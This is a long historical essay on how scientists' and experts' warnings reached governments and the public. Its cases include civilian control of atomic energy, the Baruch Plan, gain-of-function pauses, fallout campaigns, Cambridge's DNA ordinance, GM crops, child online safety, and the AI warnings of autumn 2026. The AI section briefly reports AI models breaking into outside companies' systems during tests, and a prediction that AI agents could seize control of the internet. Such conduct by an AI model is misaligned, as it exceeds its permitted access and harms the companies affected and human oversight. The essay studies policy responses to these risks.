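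The pressure on AI researchers is milder than what the physicists faced in 1948. A researcher who quarrels with an employer can usually find another well-paid job within weeks, and no congressional committee is reading the forums for signs of disloyalty. The pressure may also be harder to notice, because it works through friendships, salaries and the hope of influencing the next decision. Researchers who conclude that they have no influence can resign and say so, as several did in 2026, but they lose access to unreleased systems the day they leave, and their knowledge of those systems is out of date within months.

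## Getting governments to act

An expert's warning changes policy only if somebody in government takes it up. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer argues that this depends less on campaigners' tactics than on what is happening among policymakers. The factions that disagree about nuclear weapons usually all expect a hearing and trust the system to avoid gross mistakes, so they have little reason to involve the public, which is slow to organise and hard to steer. But a faction that is losing and feels shut out looks for allies outside government, and Meyer sees "less faith in democracy than desperation" in these appeals.

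Meyer takes the underlying idea from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed that the losing side in a fight gains by bringing more people into it. A split among policymakers is one form of political opportunity, a condition outside a movement that makes its demands easier to advance. Others include a new weapon, a newly recognised danger such as fallout from nuclear tests, and the collapse of arms talks. Campaigners can rarely create or predict these opportunities, so Meyer advises them to try far more often than they expect to succeed.

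The claim is hard to test. Policymakers are always divided over something, so a historian who knows that a campaign succeeded can usually find a split to explain the success. Officials also seldom admit that protesters influenced them, so Meyer has to infer influence from policy changes that are hard to explain otherwise. It therefore helps to look at failed warnings too, including one that failed even though the politicians who heard it agreed.

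### Civilian control of atomic energy

The US War Department began drafting a law on atomic energy before it had used the bomb. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the bill on 3 October 1945. It would have created a part-time commission open to serving military officers and set heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. May's committee held one day of hearings and was ready to proceed without more. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the bill, partly because they wanted some law in place quickly.

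Most of the younger scientists at the wartime laboratories had known nothing about the bill. They disliked the military's role and the secrecy penalties, and some took trains to Washington to tell any member of Congress who would see them. The committee reopened its hearings for a day, and Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson spoke against the bill. In November the chemist Harold Urey published an appeal in *Science* for the public to get involved. This is close to what Meyer describes, since the scientists' senior colleagues had supported the bill and the argument within government was nearly lost.

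The scientists found allies in politicians who were also losing the fight over atomic energy. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, wanted to chair a special committee on the subject, but the War Department's supporters wanted to keep it in the military committees. White House budget officials thought the commission proposed in the first bill would be too independent of the president. McMahon got his committee, and on 20 December he introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission. Truman, who had seemed to favour the first bill, came to support McMahon's.

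In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada nearly undid this. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving military officers the right to review the commission's work. The scientists, with church and women's groups, organised letters of protest, and the senators compromised on a military committee that would advise only on military uses. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, ten months after May and Johnson introduced their bill.

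The scientists got their way on who would run atomic energy but not on secrecy, one of their first objections. The Act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States. It also cut off the exchange of information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb.

### International control and the Baruch Plan

The campaign for international control began earlier, inside government. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that talks on controlling it could begin in good faith. Churchill met Bohr in May and came away irritated. In September Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in writing to reject the idea and to have someone make sure Bohr wasn't leaking information to the Russians. Bohr couldn't appeal to anybody else because the subject was secret.

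After Hiroshima, governments became much more willing to discuss international control of nuclear technology. A 2021 study by Zaidi and Dafoe, as summarised by Hatz, describes 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb. The most careful proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, much of it Oppenheimer's work. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could police a simple promise not to build bombs, because a uranium mine or a reactor looks much the same whatever its owner intends. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any country caught mining uranium would then be breaking the rules, regardless of its reasons.

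Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the report but added punishments that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. He presented it on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. On 1 July the United States tested an atomic bomb in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on the last day of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. It tested its own first bomb in August 1949.

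Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to growing Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American political manoeuvring. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz also covers, emphasise that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Their study contrasts the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the bomb away from other countries.

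Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan makes radical proposals easier to discuss today, because serious people once considered them. That is reasonable, but willingness to discuss a plan is weak evidence that anyone was close to accepting it. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, months before Baruch was appointed. A split in Washington had helped the scientists in the fight over the domestic atomic energy law, because McMahon could outmanoeuvre the War Department in the Senate. But neither he nor the Federation of American Scientists had a losing faction in Moscow to work with on international control.

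### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, often to find out which natural mutations people should watch for. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin both used US government money to produce bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half the people known to have caught it.

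In December 2011 an official US advisory board made the first, narrow demand, asking the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of the two papers. A month later 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day halt, which lasted about a year. The demand failed before the halt ended, because the board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions of the papers. Both journals had printed the work in full by June.

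The chance to get governments to act came in 2014, after accidents unrelated to these experiments. In June the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom near Washington, and the agency admitted sending out a mild flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Defenders of gain-of-function work had relied on the argument that the best laboratories don't make such mistakes.

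Within days, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group published a short statement asking for a halt to experiments that could create pandemic germs until someone had properly assessed the risks. Supporters of the research organised as well, so officials faced two groups of credentialed experts who disagreed in public. On 17 October, three years after the ferret experiments, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked other researchers to pause voluntarily. The pause at first stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed ten to go ahead.

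During the pause, officials commissioned a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, and a new review panel at the health department began to vet the riskiest proposals. The panel was a modest result for six years of argument. It reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and the department did not publish its members' names.

Covid-19 then made a dispute among specialists partisan, because many Republicans suspected that gain-of-function research had caused the pandemic. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. His executive order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and countries without adequate oversight, and paused such research in the United States until the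 new policy was ready.

The 2014 pause named three viruses, but the 2025 order covered any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have serious consequences for society. Microbiologists complained that they couldn't tell which experiments it included. In July 2025 the NIH suspended dozens of projects while it reviewed them. The 120-day deadline for a replacement policy passed in early September without one. The 2025 order gave the people who had warned about these experiments much broader restrictions on paper, but it lacked the earlier pause's clear scope and plan for ending, and laboratories were left waiting for officials to write the rule.

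### Seven hackers in the Senate

On 19 May 1998, seven members of the L0pht, a Boston hacker group, testified to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs under their online names. One of them, Mudge, said any of the seven could make the internet unusable within half an hour. They complained that software companies treated security as an afterthought. Peter Neumann, who ran the RISKS forum, testified at the same hearing.

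The senators were delighted with them. Joseph Lieberman compared them to Paul Revere, who rode overnight in 1775 to warn that British troops were coming. Three days later President Clinton signed a directive on protecting power grids, banks and other essential systems, but his officials had been working on it for months. In 2000 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Lieberman and the committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, that made federal agencies assess the security of their own computers. The law put no duties on the companies that wrote the software, and in 1999 Congress had made it harder to sue companies over computers that failed to handle the year 2000.

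No faction in Washington needed the L0pht hackers to help it win an argument, because senators of both parties agreed that security was bad. The hackers had not proposed a bill, and a law making software companies pay for their flaws would have started a fight with the most admired industry in the country. The European Union finally adopted a law setting security requirements for most digital products in October 2024, and most of its duties apply only from December 2027. The case therefore supports Meyer, though a simpler explanation is that agreeing with the hackers was politically easier than regulating software companies would have been.

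### The AI warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that he predicted large groups of AI agents could seize control of the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months, without better safeguards. AI models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests that summer, which made his prediction harder to dismiss.

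Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

Dozens of members of Congress called for action, but they wanted very different things. Representative Ted Lieu had a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others wanted a special committee. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The House had four working days left before the November elections.

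Senate talks on an AI safety bill went from hopeful to stuck in under three weeks. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). But on 16 September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". By 29 September, it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill in time, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

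President Trump opposed the push to limit AI. On 14 September he called it a "conspiracy" and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). He had taken a similar position in May, when he cancelled a signing ceremony because he feared that an order on reviewing new models would end the United States' lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He later signed a voluntary version without a ceremony. House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to him.

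The government responded on 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of checks that the companies accepted: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked why he trusted the companies to regulate themselves, he said they were "outstanding people".

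On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a short bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. The bill would have set up an AI Safety Board with the power to enforce technical standards. Companies would have had to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they threatened national security. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He said that the bill gave the board too much power, that he would prefer a role for independent judges, and that a federal law must also deal with the growing number of state AI laws. Cruz was still working on his own catastrophic-risk bill with senators from both parties.

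Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections and take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has promised to make AI a top priority. Two academics quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen that inaction hurt them and may cooperate. When Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) appeared on 4 December, Democrats had plans but no law had passed.

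Amodei renewed his appeal on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, and asks for a law built on five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a leading model or start using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test these models and could block a release or a training run.
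- Evaluators would work inside every leading company.
- A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model to build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published the next day in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

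Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in a statement that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI law, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first.

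The Compact asks much less of governments than the Baruch Plan did, since it would not take the technology away from anyone. That makes it easier to sign but less likely to restrain anybody. It could still fail to win over a rival power, as the Baruch Plan did. Amodei wants to slow American companies while using export controls to stop China from catching up, and Chinese leaders may see that strategy much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. The White House has made a little progress by agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's essay welcomes.

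### When the companies give the warning

In 1945 the War Department ran the atomic bomb programme and also wrote the first bill to regulate it. The scientists who opposed that bill succeeded by getting someone outside the department to write another. AI companies now similarly build the technology, warn about it and propose the rules for it.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that each part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, for instance by making competitors adopt the testing and auditing that it already does. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from the inside. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have influence because the law puts them there and regulators can impose enormous fines. Without such legal power, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm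 that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay them. He argues that evaluators paid well by the industry's backers would not be independent, while poorly paid ones would sit beside people earning several times as much and eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead in November.

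In *The people building the most powerful AI*, Carson (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same events. Politicians could once dismiss warnings about AI as the worries of outsiders. Now researchers from the leading companies, and two of their chief executives, say development is moving too fast, so it is much harder to argue that regulation can wait. Carson wants Congress to require companies to report incidents during internal training and testing, and to preserve the records. He also wants guaranteed access for auditors working with government examiners, and binding standards for risky internal tests. Carson co-founded Public First Action, a political group that received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026, so he is not a neutral observer, though his demands would apply to Anthropic too.

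Amodei's November essay answers part of Karpf's criticism. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he would give government the power to stop a training run. That would give evaluators the legal backing Karpf said they lacked. Anthropic has also already accepted some delays. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. These are small sacrifices for a company of its size, and it can reverse them whenever it likes.

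Nobody can be sure of Amodei's motives, so it is more useful to consider what each rule would do. A government power to block models would most restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. It is less clear whom an industry-wide speed limit would favor, because it would also slow the competitors trying to overtake them. Legislators can accept the first and be warier of the second, or adopt both and give the companies no say in choosing the regulator.

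The companies' warnings also gave the White House an easy reply. If the people who build and control AI think it is dangerous, the president can tell them to make it safe. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it "a start". Nobody could have told the physicists of 1945 to regulate themselves, because the army owned the bomb. Coxon could resist this reply more easily than Amodei because he no longer had a company to make safe.

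### Choosing a route, a demand and a moment

The five campaigns differed in how they reached officials, how much they asked for and whether they had a written proposal ready when governments had a chance to act.

| Campaign | Main route | Size of the demand | Text ready for the opening? | Time to the first binding action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Public pressure, with allies in the Senate | Narrow: who runs one agency | No, but their opponents had one | 10 months |
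| International control, 1944–46 | Private advice, then a public campaign | Sweeping | Yes, from March 1946 | None |
| Gain-of-function, 2011–14 | Official advisers, then an open dispute among experts | Fairly narrow | A short statement | 3 years, for a pause in funding |
| L0pht, 1998 | Invited testimony | Broad and unspecific | No | 2 years, and only for government computers |
| AI, from September 2026 | Resignations, essays and private talks | Everything from incident reports to a ban | Several bills, none agreed | No federal law by early December |

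Private advice is quick and spares officials the embarrassment of changing their minds in public, but it fails completely if the person at the top isn't interested. Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill but failed to persuade them. Public pressure gave the atomic scientists a second chance. It is better at blocking legislation than at getting it passed, because a bill has to survive every stage of Congress and its opponents need to win only once. This helped the scientists in 1945, when they began by blocking a bill, but in 2026 it helps the people who want no AI law, as Cruz showed with one objection.

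Narrower demands did better in these cases, but not by enough to establish a rule. Warner described his bill as "pared down as possible", and it still failed. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that sweeping demands may also shift what people are willing to discuss. Sanders's ban could make Warner's board look moderate, for example, though there is no evidence of such a shift in these cases. Sweeping demands also carry the risk that a government will adopt one before anyone has worked out what it covers, as the 2025 gain-of-function order shows.

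Having a bill ready matters most when the opening is short. The War Department nearly got its way in October 1945 because it had a bill when nobody else did, and McMahon needed about two months to produce another. AI campaigners had far less time, because the alarm began on 8 September and the House was leaving within days. A bill that senators were still negotiating had almost no chance. Even a finished bill was not enough. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal already had an AI bill and were pressing for a vote, but the leaders did not give them one. In ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Warner said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

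January will be a slower and more predictable opening, and people are drafting proposals for it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, and a framework for catastrophic risks from the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. If Trump uses his veto, Democrats will need many Republican votes, so they have to find something both parties can support. The most likely candidate is a government check on powerful models before release. Warner's bill provides for early access, Amodei asks for mandatory testing, and Hawley has argued for it on national security grounds. Cruz objected mainly to who would hold the power under Warner's bill, which negotiators can bargain over. His other condition, that a federal law must deal with the state laws, may be harder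 to meet, because supporters of AI regulation would have to give up rules they already have for one they haven't yet seen work.

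## Reaching the public

Few people read technical reports or follow a bill through committee. A technical danger usually becomes a public issue when someone shows people how it affects their own homes, neighborhoods or children, and gives them something to do about it. The atomic scientists failed to do this on American radio in 1946. Campaigners against nuclear testing did much better a decade later, when they had a narrower demand and fallout from the tests was already in milk.

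### Fallout and children's bones

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat about 85 miles away. All 23 crew members became ill, and one died that September. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the year's tests spread ash over seven thousand square miles of ocean, and that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. Until then Americans had mostly thought of the bomb as something an enemy might drop on them in a future war, but fallout came in peacetime, much of it from their own government's tests.

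People worried most about strontium-90, which nuclear explosions produce and which takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and some of it passes into their milk. Because strontium chemically resembles calcium, a child who drinks the milk builds it into growing teeth and bones, where it irradiates the marrow that makes blood cells. Scientists therefore warned of leukaemia and bone cancer. Parents could understand how the strontium reached their children without knowing physics, and doctors had told them to give their children milk.

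Scientists disagreed about how much harm fallout from nuclear tests would do. Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, and officials at the Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that fallout added only a little to the radiation everyone receives from rocks and cosmic rays. The chemist Linus Pauling replied that a tiny extra chance of cancer or a birth defect, applied to nearly three billion people and their descendants, meant many thousands of victims. Both sides used much the same measurements, but they disagreed about whether very small doses do any harm at all, which nobody could then settle, and about whether a government may impose even a small risk on children who get nothing in return.

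In January 1958 Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries. Two years later a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped collect the signatures, and he refused. The petition showed that many scientists were worried, but it gave people who weren't scientists no way to take part.

In December 1958, the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, founded by scientists and local residents, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth so that a laboratory could measure the strontium-90 in them. Each child who gave a tooth got a badge. Louise Reiss, a physician, ran the survey in its first years, and it eventually collected around 300,000 teeth.

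The survey was a slow way to measure fallout. A milk tooth takes up most of its strontium around the time of birth and falls out at least six years later, so the first results, which *Science* published in November 1961, covered only children born in the early 1950s. They showed strontium levels rising, but the most striking comparison, that children born in 1963 had around fifty times as much strontium as those born in 1950, came after governments had signed a treaty. The survey probably influenced people more by involving them than by its results, because a mother who had posted her son's tooth to a laboratory had a personal reason to read the next article about fallout.

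The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), the largest American group in the campaign, changed its advertisements in much the same direction. In November 1957 it introduced itself in *The New York Times* with the words "We are facing a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed", which would have fitted the broadcasts of 1946. Its best-remembered advertisement, from 1962, conveyed the danger without describing an explosion. It showed Benjamin Spock, whose baby-care book was in millions of American homes, frowning down at a small girl above the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried".

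SANE also learned that gathering supporters widely can expose a group to attack and division. In May 1960 thousands of people came to its rally in Madison Square Garden, where the speakers ranged from a former Republican presidential candidate to a socialist. Shortly before the rally, Senator Thomas Dodd had accused one of the event's chief organisers of being a Communist. SANE's co-chairman dismissed the man when he would not answer the charge, and the group then barred Communists from membership. Several prominent supporters and a number of local chapters left in protest. Women Strike for Peace, which began with a one-day protest in about sixty cities in November 1961, was harder to attack this way because it kept no membership lists and its members presented themselves as ordinary mothers. When the House Committee on Un-American Activities summoned some of them in December 1962, others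 filled the hearing room with flowers and crying babies.

By late 1959, Boyer reports, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium on testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had begun the year before. This was easy to support because the governments had already stopped testing, and opposition to testing weakened whenever relations with the Soviet Union got worse. But the campaigners had a great advantage in that 64% of Americans in 1959 named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. Since people already put the subject first, SANE's task was to connect their fear to a demand that governments could meet.

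The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The campaigners can't take all the credit, because the Cuban missile crisis the previous autumn had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into looking for an agreement. But Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave much of the credit to SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling. His testimony carries some weight, since he had worked for a test ban inside government and could have credited his own colleagues. The campaign also influenced what kind of treaty people would consider a success. It had presented testing as a problem of poison in children's milk, which moving the tests underground would solve. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued them.

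### Cambridge and "Genetown"

In 1976, recombinant DNA research had harmed no one, but it became a local issue in Cambridge, Massachusetts, because Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory for it inside an ageing biology building. Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, two Harvard biologists who opposed the plan, were losing the argument within the university, so they took it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He had quarrelled with Harvard for years and had once proposed turning its central lawns into a car park. Hubbard and Wald were bringing more people into the fight, as Schattschneider said losing sides do.

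Vellucci opened a public hearing on the same June evening that federal officials announced their research guidelines. Aidinoff and Kaiser quote his opening statement that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake." In July the city council asked the universities to halt the riskier experiments for three months, and the city then appointed a review board with no recombinant DNA researchers. The owner of a heating-oil company chaired the board, whose other members included a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a physician and Sheldon Krimsky, who later wrote the history of the controversy.

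The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. On some evenings researchers from Harvard and MIT explained their experiments to people who had never studied biology, and on others supporters of competing safety rules debated each other. The council could ban the research if the board failed to produce acceptable rules, so both sides had a reason to cooperate. The board recommended allowing the work under stricter conditions than the federal ones. A new five-person Biohazards Committee would oversee it, and the city would regularly inspect the laboratories. The rules applied to everyone in the city, while the federal guidelines bound only researchers with federal money. The council unanimously adopted the board's rules in February 1977.

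Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, nicknamed "Genetown". Aidinoff and Kaiser partly credit the ordinance, which they say gave laboratories clear rules and built public trust. The industry's growth did follow the ordinance, but it could have happened anyway, because Cambridge also had Harvard, MIT, nearby investors and plenty of empty industrial land.

A rough comparison with other cities suggests that a city did not need a citizens' board to attract the biotechnology industry, and that having one was not enough. Aidinoff and Kaiser list six cities where civic groups worked out their own rules: Ann Arbor, Bloomington, Madison, Princeton, Berkeley and San Diego. Berkeley and San Diego became part of leading biotechnology regions, but Bloomington, Ann Arbor and Madison did not develop an industry on the scale of Cambridge's. Genentech, the first big biotechnology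 company, started in 1976 and settled in South San Francisco without a comparable public review.

Cambridge's ordinance seems to have influenced where companies settled within the Boston area, though the best evidence for this comes from only two companies. Around 1981 a new company called Genetics Institute tried to open a laboratory in neighboring Somerville, which had no such rules. Residents objected, and the company went to Boston instead. Biogen, another early firm, moved into Cambridge at about the same time, after the city had extended its rules to cover commercial production.

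It is harder to tell whether the hearings built trust, because nobody surveyed the residents before and after. Opposition faded, but it was fading across the country as experience with the research accumulated. The case does show that ordinary people could understand a technical dispute well enough to write workable rules. Many scientists had feared that the rules would drive researchers away, but that didn't happen.

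Some AI campaigners want something similar. Pull The Plug, a British group, calls on the government in its *About Us* page to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, with experts to inform them, and to carry out whatever they decide. It matters that the decisions would be binding. The Cambridge board got the universities' full attention because a city council could close their laboratories, but no city council can stop a company from training an AI model in another country.

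### Why GM crops divided Europe and America

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have inserted or altered, usually so that the plants survive a weedkiller or resist insects. American farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. Activists on both sides of the Atlantic opposed them with similar arguments, and some groups, such as Greenpeace, campaigned on both. By 2000 the European Union had stopped approving new GM crops, but more than half of soybeans grown in the United States were GM.

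Timing partly explains this. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn the first American GM soybeans reached European ports, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Officials who said the new food was safe sounded much like the ones who had defended the beef. British shoppers hadn't objected to GM food at first. A GM tomato purée that two supermarket chains introduced earlier that year, clearly labelled and cheaper than the usual kind, sold well until the wider controversy hurt its sales. People seem to have resented the soybeans partly because nobody had given them a choice.

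European campaigners also had better targets. The sociologist Rachel Schurman emphasises that a few supermarket chains sold much of Europe's food under their own brands, and each feared losing customers to the others. In Britain, Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the other big chains followed within about a year. Activists could get products off the shelves by pressuring a few executives, without having to change every shopper's mind. Those executives were gatekeepers, like the journal editors who kept fission papers out of print in 1940.

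Approval procedures mattered too. In the European Union, a minority of governments could hold up the approval of a new crop, and in June 1999 several announced that they would. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration had decided in 1992 to treat most GM foods like any others, so activists had to change the law to stop companies, which is much harder than blocking an approval.

Campaigners for labelling genetically modified food had a much harder time in the United States than in Europe. Polls usually found that a large majority of Americans favoured labelling, but Californians rejected a proposal to require it by 51% to 49% in November 2012. Food and biotechnology companies had spent about $46 million opposing the proposal, while its supporters had spent about $9 million. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, but Congress overrode it in 2016 with a weaker national rule that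 let companies provide the information through a code that shoppers scan with their phones. In Europe, labelling had been compulsory since the late 1990s, with stricter rules from 2004, when approvals resumed. In 2015 the European Union also let its members refuse to grow crops that it had approved, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory.

American campaigners did win where they faced a few large buyers. Monsanto stopped selling its GM potatoes in 2001, after McDonald's and other companies turned them down, and shelved its GM wheat in 2004 because foreign customers did not want it. This is some evidence that market structure mattered more than any difference in national character.

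The public success of the campaign against GM foods is not evidence that the campaigners were right about the food. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods on sale were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Legislators who hear from the next campaign know that one can succeed in public without being correct.

AI campaigners have looked for similar gatekeepers, but they face a disadvantage because people who boycott a chatbot give up a product they use. Shoppers gave up almost nothing by avoiding the early GM crops, which mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

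### Children online, from pornography to product design

The movement to protect children online began with a panic. In June 1995 Senator James Exon of Nebraska showed colleagues a binder of pornographic pictures printed from the internet, and the Senate voted 84–16 for his proposal to outlaw sending "indecent" material to minors. A few weeks later TIME put a frightened child on its cover, above the word "Cyberporn". The story relied on a study by a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate, who reported that 83.5% of the images in certain online discussion groups were pornographic. Critics soon showed that these groups made up a very small part of the internet and that the study was seriously flawed, but its figures were already part of the debate in Congress.

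The Communications Decency Act became law in February 1996. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down its main restrictions, because websites could not reliably tell how old their visitors were and would have had to keep lawful material from adults as well. Congress had responded to strong public feeling with a law that could not survive in court. Congress passed a narrower law in 1998 that has lasted. It requires websites to get a parent's permission before collecting data about children under 13, which is why many services still set 13 as their minimum age.

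Campaigners made much more progress when they shifted their focus from what children might see to how companies design their products. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research that included a slide saying the company made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Bereaved parents became the movement's most effective speakers. In Britain, Ian Russell campaigned for years after his 14-year-old daughter Molly took her own life in 2017, and in 2022 a coroner found that content she had seen online contributed to her death.

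Even so, concern did not easily become law in the United States. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for a bill requiring platforms to take care that their designs did not harm children, but the House never voted on it. Australia moved much faster. In March 2024 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which blamed phones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers. Australian newspapers campaigned for an age limit, state premiers took up the idea, and in November Parliament passed a law banning social media accounts for anyone under 16.

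The rule took effect on 10 December 2025 and applies to ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The companies must enforce it and can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. By mid-January, companies had removed about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government. More than 140 academics and other experts had opposed the law in a letter that called an age limit too blunt. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenage distress comes from social media, but politicians acted because parents were sure they saw its harm at home.

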